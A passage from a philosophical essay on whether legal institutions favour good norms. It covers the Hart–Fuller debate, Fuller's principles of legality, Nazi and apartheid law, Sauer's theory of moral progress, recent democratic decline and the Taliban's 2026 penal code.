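In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied that Hart had not looked closely enough at the Nazi statutes. The 1938 statute that carried the death penalty applied to public statements, and Nazi courts had extended it to private ones. A 1934 statute punished private remarks with imprisonment, but only if the speaker should have realised that they would reach the public. Hart saw a conflict between valid law and morality, but Fuller thought the military court had barely followed the law. Fuller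 defended the postwar courts, which had to act quickly, although he agreed with Hart and Radbruch that a retroactive statute would have been the best solution.

Both men had some of the facts wrong. David Dyzenhaus, in *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited*, relies on corrections that H. O. Pappe published in 1960. The court in Bamberg accepted that a statute might be void for violating natural law, but held that these statutes did not violate it because they demanded only silence. It thought the military judges had done their duty. It found the wife guilty because she had no duty to report her husband and had used the military court as her instrument. Hart later acknowledged the correction and asked readers to treat his version as hypothetical.

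In a very similar case in 1952, the Federal Supreme Court's reasoning was closer to Fuller's. It held that the military court itself had acted unlawfully, because a man talking to his wife could not be assumed to expect her to repeat his words, and because death was a grossly disproportionate sentence. The wife in that case had insisted on testifying even after the presiding judge warned her that her husband could die.

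The 1952 ruling supports Fuller's account of how Nazi courts worked, because the judges could condemn the military court by ordinary German legal standards. But it does not show that those standards would always protect people. The Nazis could have published a clear statute punishing all private criticism of Hitler with death, and a court could have followed it exactly.

### Fuller's eight principles

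Fuller thought that law had an "inner morality" that even selfish rulers must respect if they want to govern by rules. A king who forgets his own orders, and so rewards disobedience and punishes loyalty, will never get what he wants. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller developed this example into the story of Rex, a king who fails to make law in eight ways. The table combines Jeremy Waldron's names for the eight principles with the failures listed in *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008).

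| Principle | How a ruler breaks it |
|---|---|
| Generality | Decides every case separately, without rules |
| Publicity | Hides the rules from the people they bind |
| Prospectivity | Abuses rules that apply to past acts |
| Intelligibility | Writes rules that people cannot understand |
| Consistency | Makes rules that contradict one another |
| Practicability | Demands what people cannot do |
| Stability | Changes the rules too often for anyone to plan |
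| Congruence | Announces one set of rules and enforces another |

Fuller held that a total failure on any one of these leaves no legal system, while lesser failures leave a worse one. His case that the principles also restrain evil has roughly these steps:

1. Rulers who govern by law must announce rules and keep to them.
2. They therefore give up secrecy and the power to punish on impulse.
3. They also have to put their aims into words and justify their decisions, and people hesitate to do that with cruelty.
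4. Serious evil usually depends on secrecy, impulse or a refusal to give reasons.
5. So evil rulers will tend to break the principles, and rulers who keep them will tend to do less evil.

The second step is sound, because a ruler who has published a rule and means to keep it has fewer options than one who has not. The third is more doubtful. Fuller believed that goodness fits better with coherence than evil does, so people who have to explain their decisions will generally make better ones. He conceded that this might seem naive. Hart had already described a Nazi judge who chooses a sentence that will terrorise the public while leaving the prisoner's family just enough hope to keep them obedient. Such a judge could give coherent reasons for every part of the decision.

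South Africa provides some evidence of the hesitation Fuller had in mind. *Law, Race and Color in South Africa* points out that the word "apartheid" appeared nowhere in the country's statutes. The 1952 Act that made Africans carry passbooks had "Abolition of Passes" in its title. The legislators were embarrassed enough to choose that title, but they still passed the law. Virginia's assembly, by contrast, made slavery hereditary without embarrassment, in a single public sentence.

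The fourth step fails where the people in power think their cause is just. They do not need to hide a racial hierarchy from voters who want one, and they may want the people at the bottom of it to know the rules in detail.

### Raz's knife

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1977 that the rule of law is like the sharpness of a knife. Sharpness makes a knife cut well, whether someone uses it to slice bread or to stab a person. Similarly, public and stable rules make law better at guiding behaviour, whether a government uses it for good or bad ends. Raz thought that a legal system based on racial segregation and religious persecution could in principle satisfy the rule of law better than the Western democracies did.

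He still valued the rule of law because it protects people from dangers that law itself creates, such as punishment under a retroactive statute, and respects their ability to plan their lives. But people can plan around unjust rules too. For example, a farmer who knows he may not buy land outside the reserves can at least avoid wasting money on a void contract.

Raz later tied the rule of law more closely to good government. According to *Lost Virtue* (2018), he came to think that its virtue is that it tends to ensure that governments act with the manifest intention of serving the people they govern. A government that makes honest mistakes about those people's interests does not violate the rule of law. On this view, a government that openly served only one race would violate it, but one that sincerely thought segregation was good for everyone might not. South African ministers often described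 apartheid as "separate development" for the benefit of each group, so whether their government violated the rule of law would depend on whether they meant it.

### Whether wicked rulers need law

Raz showed that evil rulers could use legality. In an exchange that began around 2000, the philosophers Matthew Kramer and Nigel Simmonds argued about whether such rulers have good reason to use it. Kramer thinks they often do, because people obey commands to stay out of trouble, and rulers who punish the obedient remove that incentive. Rulers with large ambitions also need thousands of officials to work together, which is difficult without clear rules.

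The earlier formula for sanctions helps to make his point precise. Let *r* be the chance that someone who complies with a rule will suffer the punishment anyway. A self-interested person then complies when

(q − r) × s > c

Suppose that people who break a rule have a 60% chance of being punished, the penalty is 5, and the burden of complying is 2. If those who obey are never punished, breaking the rule carries an expected penalty of 3, so people comply. If 30% of those who obey are also punished, disobeying raises the expected penalty by only 1.5, which is less than the burden of complying, so people might as well disobey.

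Simmonds replies that rulers can beat or arrest opponents who have broken no law and leave everyone else alone. Quiet citizens still have as much reason to pay their taxes, and they also learn to avoid anything that might displease the government. A ruler who kept strictly to published rules would give opponents a safe area to organise in. Simmonds concludes that rulers who care only about their own power have reason to depart from legality, while good rulers have reason to value it because it protects people from the arbitrary power of others.

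Kramer answers that a regime can forbid opposition by law and leave no such safe area. That is true up to a point, but legislators cannot foresee every kind of opposition, and a ban wide enough to cover it all would give officials so much discretion that it would hardly work as a rule. Many rulers are afraid of losing power and also want to run a lasting hierarchy, with land registers, separate schools and a supply of labour. Simmonds seems to have the better argument about the first motive, but Kramer has the better argument about the second.

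### Nazi Germany

Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish lawyer, practised in Berlin under the Nazi regime until he fled in 1938. In *The Dual State* (1941) he described two systems of government operating side by side. The "normative state" consisted of courts and officials who applied statutes and enforced contracts. The "prerogative state" consisted mainly of the party and the secret police, who could use violence without legal limits. The legal basis for the prerogative state was an emergency decree of February 1933 that suspended basic liberties.

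Fraenkel argued that the courts survived because a capitalist economy needs people to honour contracts and know who owns what. But the political authorities could declare any matter political and take it over. The Gestapo could arrest people at the courtroom door after a court had acquitted them. The 1933 decree was supposed to prevent Communist violence, yet courts let the police use it against church groups on the theory that these groups indirectly helped the Communists.

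Fuller had noticed a similar division. He wrote that legality had broken down most severely where the Nazi regime's aims were worst, while ordinary private law suffered much less, and he doubted that this was an accident. After the purge of June 1934, in which the Nazis killed more than seventy members of their own party, Hitler's cabinet passed a law that retroactively approved "the measures taken". There were also rumours of a secret law authorising the killings in the concentration camps.

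Nazi Germany carried out much of its persecution of Jews through published law. A statute of April 1933 removed most Jewish civil servants. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took away Jews' political rights and banned them from marrying other Germans, and a decree that November defined Jews mainly by their grandparents' religion. Later decrees barred Jews from professions and businesses, imposed compulsory names on them and, in 1941, required them to wear a yellow star. Kristen Rundle, in *The impossibility of an exterminatory legality*, argues that legal philosophers have neglected this experience. Law shaped Jewish life in Germany for years, but the regime did not carry out its extermination programme through law.

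Rundle's explanation builds on Fuller's view that law is directed at people who can respond to it. A Jewish doctor could read a decree, see which patients she might still treat and decide whether to emigrate. Her choices were cruelly narrow, but the decree still presupposed that she could follow a rule. A programme to kill every Jew gave her no rule to follow. No published statute ordered the murders, and from July 1943 a decree left the punishment of Jews to the police instead of the courts.

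An article in JUSTICE, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, gives law a much larger role in the genocide. Judges stayed in office, trained lawyers interpreted Nazi policy, and officials published decrees in the usual gazette. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the regime used law to identify, isolate and impoverish the people it later murdered. The November 1941 decree let the state take the property of Jews once they had crossed the border, including many of those it deported to their deaths.

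"Impossibility" may also be too strong. A statute ordering officials to kill everyone in a defined group would give the officials, though not the victims, a rule they could follow. The Nazis chose secrecy for other reasons too, including fear of public reaction and the wish to keep victims from resisting. The history supports the more modest claim that a government intent on extermination has strong reasons to avoid open law.

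### Apartheid's judges

*Spirit Without Letter* questions whether Nazi Germany is a good test of Hart's or Fuller's views, since the regime had inherited a decaying legal system. Apartheid South Africa is in some ways a better test. Its government also inherited courts and a common law, but it added to them for four decades and cared about keeping to legal forms.

Fuller thought that South Africa supported his view. He claimed in 1964 that its racial legislation departed grossly from the inner morality of law. He had a point about clarity and stability, since boards felt people's earlobes to determine their race and the definition of a white person changed repeatedly. But these problems mainly affected people near the boundary between racial categories. Most black South Africans knew exactly how the law classified them and where it forbade them to live.

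Dyzenhaus examined the judges in *Hard Cases in Wicked Legal Systems* (1991). Some thought their task was to find out what Parliament had wanted and give effect to it. Others read statutes in the light of common-law principles of liberty and equal treatment, unless Parliament had clearly excluded them. The choice affected the outcome of several cases:

- In 1950 the Appellate Division held that the railways could not reserve carriages for white passengers and leave white people free to use all the rest, because Parliament had not authorised unequal treatment.
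- In 1961 the same court found an implied power to treat races unequally in the Group Areas Act, although no section granted one. It reasoned that Parliament must have expected substantial inequality.
- In 1964 it denied books and writing materials to Albie Sachs, a lawyer whom the police had held without charge, because comforts might defeat the purpose of making detainees talk.
- In 1986 it upheld the release of Paddy Kearney, a church worker, because the police had to show reasonable grounds for detaining him and had not done so.

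Dyzenhaus concludes that positivist habits of interpretation made judges more useful to the government. Judges who followed the common-law approach at least forced ministers to respect its principles or abandon them openly. This constrained the government, but Parliament often chose to abandon the principles, and its majority lost little politically by doing so. The approach also depended on what the common law contained. A judge in a society whose common law assumed slavery might find that it supported only the master.

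In 1984 the legal scholar Raymond Wacks called on South Africa's liberal judges to resign, arguing that a judge who had to apply the system's own principles could not do justice. John Dugard, a human rights lawyer, replied that they could still help people by staying. Dyzenhaus (2022) returns to this dispute in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, and to the problem of how a judge can call a law valid but refuse to apply it. Kearney's release is evidence for Dugard's side. But every fair judgment also made the system look more respectable, and nobody has a way to weigh that harm against the good judges did for the people they helped.

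The state carried out most of apartheid through law, including removals, pass arrests and unequal schools, but the worst violence against its opponents was often outside the law. Police tortured detainees, and a secret unit based at a farm called Vlakplaas murdered activists, though no statute allowed either. Detention without trial was lawful, but it made torture much easier. A published Act of 1963 let the police hold people for ninety days at a time and barred courts from releasing them, so the law hardly protected detainees. Waldron argues that Fuller's list of principles needs a companion list of procedures, such as a hearing at which people can challenge the evidence against them. The 1963 Act satisfied Fuller's principles far better than Waldron's procedural requirements.

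### The methods that legality limits

Strict legality would have prevented the retroactive approval of the 1934 murders, the prosecution of private remarks under a statute about public ones, and the police killings at Vlakplaas. These are substantial protections. Hart partly conceded this point to Fuller, later accepting that governing by rules is connected with justice, but adding that it is "unfortunately compatible with very great iniquity". In *Positivism and Legality*, Waldron (2008) finds Hart inconsistent about whether legality has any moral significance.

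Hart's 1958 essay describes how a society could still apply hideously oppressive laws with perfect impartiality and leave a large slave population unprotected from violence. Rules must protect some people, or nobody would have a reason to support them, but those people may be only the masters. *The Rule of Law and Equality* makes the related point that a state can meet the standards of legality for some people and not for others. White South Africans had reliable courts and secure property for most of the period in which the police could detain black activists indefinitely.

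A stricter definition of legality could close this gap. *Rule of Law a Basic Account* includes a principle of generality that requires the state to justify legal distinctions with reasons it can offer to everyone subject to them. Apartheid and slavery would fail that test however clearly legislators drafted the statutes. But the principle excludes them through a moral requirement of equality, as the second part of Radbruch's formula does. It gives no reason to think that clear, public and stable rules will exclude unjust content by themselves.

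Legality also mostly limits evils that institutions do not need to preserve. A secret murder or a retroactive decree, for example, can achieve its purpose without being repeated. But rulers who want a hierarchy to last for generations have to teach each new official and child where people belong, so they have good reason to make its rules clear, public and stable.

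## Whether institutions favour better norms in the long run

Clear and public rules do not keep unjust norms out of law, but unjust norms might still become less common over time. People might abandon them more often than good ones, or the societies that keep them might fail. Institutions could then preserve both kinds of norm for a while, as premise 1 claims, and still end up with mostly good ones.

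### Sauer's claim about direction

Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement. He does not think that anything guarantees progress or that societies are heading for a perfect final state, and he expects periods of decline. He thinks improvement is nevertheless the long-run tendency, for roughly these reasons:

1. Each generation copies the norms of the one before imperfectly, so norms gradually change.
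2. Some of the changes are random, but others are not. People tend to drop rules that do nothing for them, and they copy or move to societies where people live better.
3. As a society grows, more strangers have to cooperate, and fair terms make their cooperation more reliable.
4. Institutions store the improvements, so the next generation can add to them.

On his account, moral progress happens when institutions make people better off through cooperation that is open to more and more of them.

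One of his examples is Magdeburg, a German trading town whose laws more than 80 other cities copied over several centuries. Under these laws, a father was no longer liable for a murder his son committed. This was fairer than the older custom, and it probably deterred crime better, because a murderer could no longer shift part of the penalty onto his relatives. Towns that copied the laws because they wanted Magdeburg's success also adopted this fairer rule.

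But legislators copied slave codes in the same way. Barbados, which planters considered a success, passed a comprehensive slave law in 1661. Jamaica adopted much of it three years later, and South Carolina's planters then drew on these Caribbean laws for their own.

Sauer expects norms to fade if they have "no emotional resonance, no social power, no promise of protection". Many pointless rules probably do disappear for this reason, but racial hierarchy and caste had considerable social power. He also argues that social movements improve societies on balance, because failed movements change little while successful ones have lasting effects. This argument holds only if most successful movements are good. The movement that brought the National Party to power in 1948 also succeeded, and it led to apartheid.

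Sauer's evidence comes mostly from the past two centuries. Extreme poverty has fallen, and life expectancy has doubled. He also cites the World Values Survey, which has tracked opinion in many countries since 1981, and reports that each generation is more liberal than the last. If moral change were aimless, he argues, improvement, stagnation and decline would follow one another in no particular order, and the changes would not fit together as well as they do. For example, societies that turned against discrimination did not generally turn against democracy at the same time.

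Sauer concedes that for most of human history there was little or no progress of this kind. He suggests that improvement comes in bursts that start slowly, speed up and then level off. This may be right, but it is hard to test because it allows for a very long standstill, a sudden rise and a later decline. The countries in the recent burst also traded with, copied and conquered one another, so they are not independent cases. Sauer also calls factory farming a tremendous moral regress, which might cancel all the gains in human life, depending on how much animals matter.

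### The random-walk objection

Even a real trend towards present values might not be progress. *Whither Moral Progress?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses the objection that people who measure progress by closeness to their own values will see progress even in aimless change.

Suppose a society's values are a point on a line, and in each generation a coin toss moves the point one step to the left or right. Nothing pulls it in either direction. The table gives the average distance between past values and today's over many such walks:

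| Generations ago | Average distance from today's values |
|---|---|
| 64 | 6.4 steps |
| 16 | 3.1 steps |
| 4 | 1.5 steps |
| 0 | 0 steps |

Past values necessarily seem to approach ours because we measure their distance from the point where the walk ended. People 64 generations ago could have made the same table with themselves in the bottom row. Our values would have been 6.4 steps from theirs on average, and they might have seen the difference as decline.

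Yudkowsky first replies that people do not automatically regard their own morality as the best possible. For example, he is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees and can easily imagine descendants who condemn how we treat these animals. But he admits this does not prove that past moral changes were improvements.

A reader of his essay proposed counting reversals to test whether moral change has a direction. In a random walk, about half of all steps reverse the previous one. If 80% of steps go in one direction, only 32% are reversals. The abolition of slavery looks directional by this test, because few countries legally restored slavery after ending it. France is an exception. It abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802.

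Institutions make norms hard to change, so reversals will be rare whether a norm first changed for better or worse. The norm of marrying within one's caste, for example, has hardly reversed in many centuries. A low count of reversals may therefore be evidence of entrenchment rather than improvement.

A better way to measure progress is to apply one standard to every period instead of judging by present values. One such standard is the share of children who die before the age of five, which parents in any century would have wanted to fall. It has fallen enormously over the past two centuries, and the choice of endpoint cannot explain that improvement. This method is harder to apply to sexual morality or religious freedom, because people in earlier periods would have disputed the standard.

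Sauer adds that modern values grew out of dissatisfaction with earlier ones. He imagines a society of chess players in which many people do badly, some demand rules more like those of poker, and the new rules gradually win support because they suit more people. This is a good reply where people have lived under both arrangements and those who fared worst under the old one prefer the new. Freed slaves in the United States, for example, did not campaign to return to slavery. But dissatisfied people can also persuade one another to accept something worse, as many Germans did in the 1930s.

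### Whether "inclusive" assumes the answer

Sauer ties progress to what Acemoglu and Robinson call inclusive institutions, which provide secure property, impartial law and public services, as opposed to extractive ones. The evidence includes comparisons of places with similar geography and culture but different institutions, such as North and South Korea, or the two halves of Nogales, a town divided by the US-Mexico border. People on the side with more inclusive institutions are much richer.

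Part of the claim that inclusive institutions bring moral progress is true by definition. Sauer counts wider access to cooperation as progress, and an inclusive institution is one that gives wide access. The claim that inclusive institutions also improve well-being is not circular, because an institution could let everyone take part and still leave them poor. The comparison between North and South Korea is good evidence that inclusion usually helps.

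People who accept content neutrality can agree that the content of institutions affects how well people live. To answer them, a critic would have to show that inclusive institutions last longer or spread further than extractive ones. But North Korea's government has survived since 1948 despite the country's poverty, and Sauer grants that extractive institutions have been the rule for most of history.

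In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that both inclusive and extractive institutions can sustain themselves. Inclusive institutions spread power so widely that no group can easily shut the others out, which they call a virtuous circle. They also describe a vicious circle, in which extractive institutions make a few people rich enough to stay in control. Even a successful revolt may only replace the elite, since whoever takes over an extractive state has a strong reason to keep it extractive.

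An institution can also serve most people well and treat the rest terribly. Sauer requires inclusive institutions to be open to all "or at last the vast majority". Enslaved people made up about 13% of the US population in 1860, so institutions that served everyone else would have met this condition. A stricter definition that required fair access for every person would rule out slavery, but it would also assume much of the justice that inclusiveness was supposed to explain.

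### Competition between groups

Groups with damaging norms may lose members, wars or trade to groups with better ones. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated in 1995, from records of how often groups in New Guinea died out, that a norm that helped its group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Footbinding lasted about that long. Copying a successful neighbour is faster, but people can also copy harmful norms, as they did with the slave codes.

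Competition also rewards norms that help a group at its rivals' expense. Suppose a group of 100 people adopts a norm of raiding a neighbouring group of the same size, and each raider gains 3 while each neighbour loses 5. The raiders gain 300 in total and their neighbours lose 500, so the two groups together are 200 worse off. But the raiders have gained on their neighbours, so they are likely to win the next fight as well.

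Sauer replies that slavery and colonialism enriched elites but harmed whole economies, and that the parts of the Americas that relied most on slaves were never the richest. The second claim is doubtful for the colonial period. The economic historians Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimate that in 1774 the southern colonies had a higher income per person than the northern ones, even counting slaves. The South had lost this lead by 1860, and it then lost the Civil War to a richer and more populous North. Slavery may well have been a disadvantage in the end, but slaveholders had profited from it for generations and used the proceeds to defend it.

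Conquest could benefit the conquerors for a long time. European empires spread their laws and religions across the Americas with the help of weapons and epidemic disease, which had nothing to do with the merits of either side's morality.

Migration favours good norms more reliably than war does, because people usually leave for places where they expect better treatment. But a state can escape much of the pressure from migration by controlling movement. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall, which kept most of the rest in for another 28 years. Fugitive slave laws also kept people from leaving, and South Africa's pass laws kept Black people out of the cities.

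### The cost of repression

Sauer also draws on the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who argued in 1997 that the injustice of slavery helped to end it. Slaves wanted material comfort, control over their own lives and respect, and slavery denied them all three. According to Cohen, this denial made slavery unjust and led slaves to run away, work slowly and rebel. Masters had to pay for force, whereas a society of free workers could rely more on willing cooperation. On this view, an unjust institution is weaker than a just one, other things being equal.

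Apartheid, with its hundreds of arrests a day, fits this argument well. But the people who control a hierarchy compare the cost of force with what they personally gain from the hierarchy. If masters take 10 a year from each of 100 slaves and spend 300 on guards and patrols, they keep 700. Free labour would save them the 300 and might make the whole society richer, but the masters would be worse off unless their share of the new wealth came to more than 700. Slavery in Virginia was profitable for masters in this way, and it lasted two centuries. Slaves rebelled many times in the Americas, but only Haiti's revolt ended slavery throughout a country.

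Other hierarchies need little force, so they may be stable even when they are unjust. Parents bound their own daughters' feet, and neighbours enforced caste largely by refusing to deal with anyone who broke its rules.

Cohen's argument also depends on victims being able to resist. Animals on factory farms can't organise, flee in large numbers or appeal to foreign opinion, and the industry has grown to an unprecedented size. We should expect this if resistance is what makes injustice hard to sustain. That mechanism would protect victims who can cause trouble for their oppressors much more than those too weak to do so.

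### Institutions that let people object

Votes, newspapers and courts make it easier to resist. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. A government that faces elections and hostile reporters has good reason to send food before many people die. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials sent inflated harvest figures to their superiors, the state went on taking grain, and tens of millions of people died.

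The best reply to content neutrality is probably that open institutions respond to what a norm does. Cruel rules give the people under them reason to complain, and open institutions let those complaints have consequences. Good rules can provoke complaints too, as abolition did among slaveholders, but if everyone can object, the slaveholders' complaints have to compete with those of the people they enslaved.

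Open institutions respond best to harms that are sudden and easy to see. Sen contrasted India's success in preventing famines with its failure to end ordinary malnutrition, and Indian prisons kept assigning work by caste for 74 years under a democratic constitution. Open institutions also respond mainly to insiders. Under apartheid, white South Africans used elections, newspapers and independent courts mostly to settle disputes among themselves. Animals and people not yet born cannot bring complaints to any institution themselves.

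### How gains can be lost

Open institutions can correct mistakes only while they remain open. Buchanan and Powell argue that people include outsiders under favourable conditions, which Sauer and colleagues say exist in some modern societies. If Buchanan and Powell are right, gains in inclusion are at risk when those conditions change. People who believe outsiders threaten their safety or livelihood become less willing to include them, and leaders can spread that belief through propaganda even if there is no threat. Sauer also allows for such reversals, but Buchanan and Powell do not think history has a built-in tendency to repair them.

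A reversal can be much faster than the progress it undoes. In the earlier example, institutions kept 90% of good norms and 80% of bad ones in each generation, and the good share rose from 75% to 91% over ten generations. If a new government then kept 90% of the bad norms but only 30% of the good ones, the good share would fall to 76% in a single generation.

### Democracy since 2005

Sauer wrote in 2023 that long-term trends "unequivocally point in the direction of further democratization". More recent figures come from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that combines ratings from thousands of experts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, report a sharp change over twenty years:

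| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
| World population living in democracies | 50% | 26% |
| World population living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |

At the end of 2025 the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Liberal democracies have strong courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as free elections. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than fifty years, though its elections remained largely unaffected.

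The size of the decline depends on how researchers calculate the average. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy is back to where it was in 1995, about 10% below its peak in 2012. If countries are weighted by population, it is back to where it was in 1978, about 30% below its peak in 2003. A few large countries account for much of the difference. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. Most of this fall is due to India, whose 1.4 billion people V-Dem now counts as living in an autocracy.

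Some political scientists doubt that democracy has declined so much. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that measures more objective than expert ratings, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a global decline, and that the experts may have become gloomier. Staffan Lindberg, the V-Dem project's founding director, thinks the present wave of autocratisation is slower and less violent than those of the twentieth century, according to Re: Russia. Nord and colleagues find that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed.

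Sauer's claim still looks reasonable over two centuries, since almost nobody lived in a democracy in 1800. The claim allows for setbacks, so two decades of democratic decline cannot refute it. But "unequivocally" was too strong even in 2023, because by V-Dem's figures democracy had already been declining for a decade or two. Many of the governments responsible were elected and then censored the media or weakened the courts, so democratic institutions did not reliably protect themselves.

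### Afghanistan's new codes

The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 without having to win an election. At the time, Afghanistan had a constitution that guaranteed equality before the law and a 2009 law banning 22 forms of violence against women, with special prosecutors and courts to enforce it. The Taliban declared the existing laws void and dismantled those courts. They closed secondary schools and universities to women and girls and barred women from most work with aid organisations.

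The Taliban then began to turn separate orders into codes. Their August 2024 law on promoting virtue and preventing vice consolidated earlier decrees and tightened restrictions on women, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2026). It requires women to cover their faces in public and treats their voices as something to conceal.

In early January 2026 the Taliban's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, approved a penal code of 119 articles for the courts. Clark, in *Inside the Islamic Emirate's Penal Code*, reports that someone in the government leaked it to the human rights organisation Rawadari. The code sets these penalties, among others:

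| Offence | Prison term |
|---|---|
| A husband beats his wife badly enough to break a bone, open a wound or leave severe bruises | 15 days |
| A wife repeatedly stays with her family against her husband's wishes and a court's order | 3 months |
| Someone makes animals fight | 5 months |
| Someone wounds another person | 6 months |

The code also requires two women to make an accusation that one man could make alone. It divides offenders by social class, so a judge may merely speak to a religious scholar about an offence for which a lower-class person would be beaten.

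Article 4 of the Taliban's criminal code lets "a husband or the master of a slave" carry out some punishments, in the translation published as Afghanistan Analysts Network's *Penal Code for Courts* (2026). Amnesty International's *The Taliban Must Immediately Revoke the Criminal Procedure Regulation of the Courts* (2026) notes that Afghanistan abolished slavery in 1923. ReliefWeb's *COI Query* reports only that some sources think the code indirectly authorises slavery. No article in the code has a title about acquiring or owning slaves, so the wording may come from older legal texts. Even so, the Taliban's leader, Akhundzada, approved a code in which slavery is an ordinary legal status.

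Older texts certainly shaped other parts of the code. Its footnotes cite a commentary by Ibn Abidin, a Syrian jurist who died in 1836, to justify the class distinctions. Taliban officials said they had enforced an earlier version in the areas they controlled before 2021. This fits the storage theory well, since scholars and insurgent courts kept the norms through two decades of hostile government, and the Taliban retrieved them when they took over the state.

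How far judges apply the code is unclear. Amnesty International asked the Taliban in February whether enforcement had begun and had received no answer by early March, although one news outlet had reported a prosecution for insulting the leader. Women's lives may also have changed less than the law has, because, as Clark stresses, police and courts often discriminated against women under the previous government too. The earlier reforms depended heavily on foreign money and troops, and had little time to become established in much of the country.

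Sauer is right that an occasional "backward theocracy" does not disprove a general tendency. But he also argues that some debates are over for good, and finds it inconceivable that Denmark would bring back slavery or stop women from voting. Denmark is rich, peaceful and stable, and Buchanan and Powell think inclusion requires conditions of this kind. Afghanistan, by contrast, had been at war for most of the previous four decades.

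### What remains of content neutrality

None of these replies refutes the "no guarantee" reading, according to which institutions may encode bad norms. Sauer accepts this reading when he allows for regress and badly designed institutions. The "no tendency" reading is probably false, because institutions that let people object to the rules they live under will correct some wrongs that closed institutions leave in place, even if they are slow and often ignore outsiders.

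A rule's survival can be evidence that it is a good rule, but the strength of that evidence depends on the kind of institution. If a rule has survived fifty years in which the people it burdens could vote, publish and sue, its survival counts somewhat in its favour. It counts for much less if those people had to keep quiet. The Taliban's justice ministry announced in January 2026 that objecting to its laws is a crime, so even if the new code lasts a century, that won't be evidence that Afghan women found it fair.

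## The case for continuing scrutiny and the objections to it

A rule that nobody may criticise can last a century without anyone finding out whether it is a good one. Someone has to examine it, with a real possibility of changing it. The case for doing this continually has four steps:

1. Encoded norms may be wrong.
2. People pay less attention to a norm once an institution has encoded it.
3. An institution repeats any error in a norm each time officials apply it.
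4. So people need to examine encoded norms by some means other than the routines that preserve them.

Past institutions encoded many bad norms, and present ones probably do too. Sauer quotes the philosopher Evan Williams on the Romans, who thought themselves civilised for abolishing human sacrifice while still crucifying people and owning slaves. Even a society with very good judgement would probably have some bad norms. If it has 200 important norms, and each independently has a 99% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all are acceptable is about 13%.

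The claim about attention is most plausible for people who administer a norm or benefit from it. That is enough for the argument, since they usually have the most power to change the norm. Clerks who checked passbooks could stop thinking about the pass laws, but the workers who had to carry passbooks could not. Encoding a norm can even attract criticism, because critics can quote a written rule. Sukanya Shantha could put the prison manuals in front of judges, whereas people shunned by their village have no document to challenge. Inattention is also not always a fault. *Nudges, norms and moral progress* (Ivanković and Kudlek, 2025) cites Raz's view that it is more admirable never to think of killing anyone than to consider it and decide against it.

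Repetition affects who suffers errors more than how many errors occur. Suppose officials make ten decisions about each of 1,000 people. If they use their own judgement and err at random 5% of the time, they make about 500 errors, and about 400 people suffer at least one. If they instead apply a rule that wrongs the same 50 people every time, they also make 500 errors, but those 50 people suffer all of them. The other 950 are not wronged and can easily outvote them. A rule is also easier to repair than scattered bad judgements, because a single repeal can stop all 500 errors.

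The conclusion needs one more premise, that scrutiny corrects more than it damages. Scrutiny must also extend to the norm itself. Sandra Laing's appeals dealt for months with her racial category but not with the rule that made it matter. Most objections to scrutiny concern whether critics can do any better.

### Knowledge that no critic can state

The politician and writer Edmund Burke argued in 1790, against the French revolutionaries, that each person's private stock of reason is small and that people do better to draw on what many generations have learned. The economist Friedrich Hayek developed a similar view in the twentieth century. According to ISI's *Hayek on the Role of Reason in Human Affairs*, he believed that liberal institutions depend on people's willingness to follow some inherited rules whose purpose they cannot fully understand.

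In Sauer's example of such a rule, some tribes decide where to hunt by watching how birds fly, because they believe the gods reveal the right place this way. The method works because it makes the choice random, which presumably keeps the animals from learning where the hunters will appear. A sceptic would be right to deny that birds carry messages from the gods, but hunters who abandoned the method and kept returning to their favourite spot might go hungry.

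Hayek thought inherited rules should be open to criticism. In a 1970 lecture, which Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021) reproduces in part, he said that social scientists must be free to examine and judge "every single value of our society". But they can't question every value at once, so they have to test each one by its fit with the others, which they take for granted in the meantime. This answers much of the common complaint, discussed in Econlib's *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism*, that his theory requires blind submission to whatever an unplanned process produces. Burke was also open to reform, and in 1780 he drafted a plan to regulate the slave trade and eventually end it.

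A rule's hidden purpose may also be bad. Generations of landowners could have refined a caste rule until it supplied them with cheap labour, and the rule would then contain real knowledge about how to exploit people. In his work on markets, Hayek argued that no planner can gather all the knowledge scattered among millions of people, which is why prices are so useful. Knowledge of how much a rule harms people is scattered too. A Brahmin household may have no idea how much time a Dalit family loses by walking past the nearest well, and if the family dare not complain, that loss will never influence how the tradition develops. A rule is therefore more likely to contain unstated wisdom if the people it burdened could have changed it.

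### Leaving cultural evolution alone

Sauer argues that "non-intervention" in cultural evolution is, for the most part, the best way to bring about moral progress, because even the cleverest designers could not invent institutions as good as those that have evolved. This is a reasonable warning about designing a society from scratch. But seeing that a rule does harm takes much less foresight, although removing it can still have unexpected effects.

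The advice is hard to apply to a law that already exists. A legislator who left South Africa's pass laws alone let the police keep making hundreds of arrests a day. The government also designed much of apartheid within a few years, so those laws did not emerge from slow, unplanned change.

Critics are also part of cultural evolution. Sauer himself lists new moral insights and social movements among the causes of progress, and he points out that people can't tell from an intuition alone whether it needs checking. He favours "reflexive institutions", which use knowledge of human bias to limit its effects. For example, journal editors can hide authors' names from reviewers, but somebody had to notice the bias before anyone could design that rule. Sauer's position is most consistent if he means only that nobody should try to replace a whole moral culture by plan. Hayek would agree, and a critic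 could still challenge one norm at a time.

### Reopening settled questions

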